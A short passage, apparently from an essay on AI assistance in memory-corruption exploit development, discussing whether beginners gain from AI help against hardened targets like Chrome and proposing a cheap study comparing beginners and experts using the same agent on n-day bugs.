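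Nobody has measured what share of beginners succeed at memory-corruption exploits with AI help, which matters more than how much each one gains. So far, the documented gains on hardened targets such as Chrome have gone to skilled people. That could change quickly, because the better models need less of the expert supervision that was necessary in April. Choosing a promising bug and recognising when an exploit only appears to work may stay hard for longer, because a beginner who gets either wrong may not find out.

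A direct test of what the operator contributes would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give beginners and experts the same agent and ten n-days, let each person choose which to attempt, and record every message they send. The July run on Chrome cost about $1,600, so 20 similar runs would cost around $32,000, less than XBOW spent on its one exploit.
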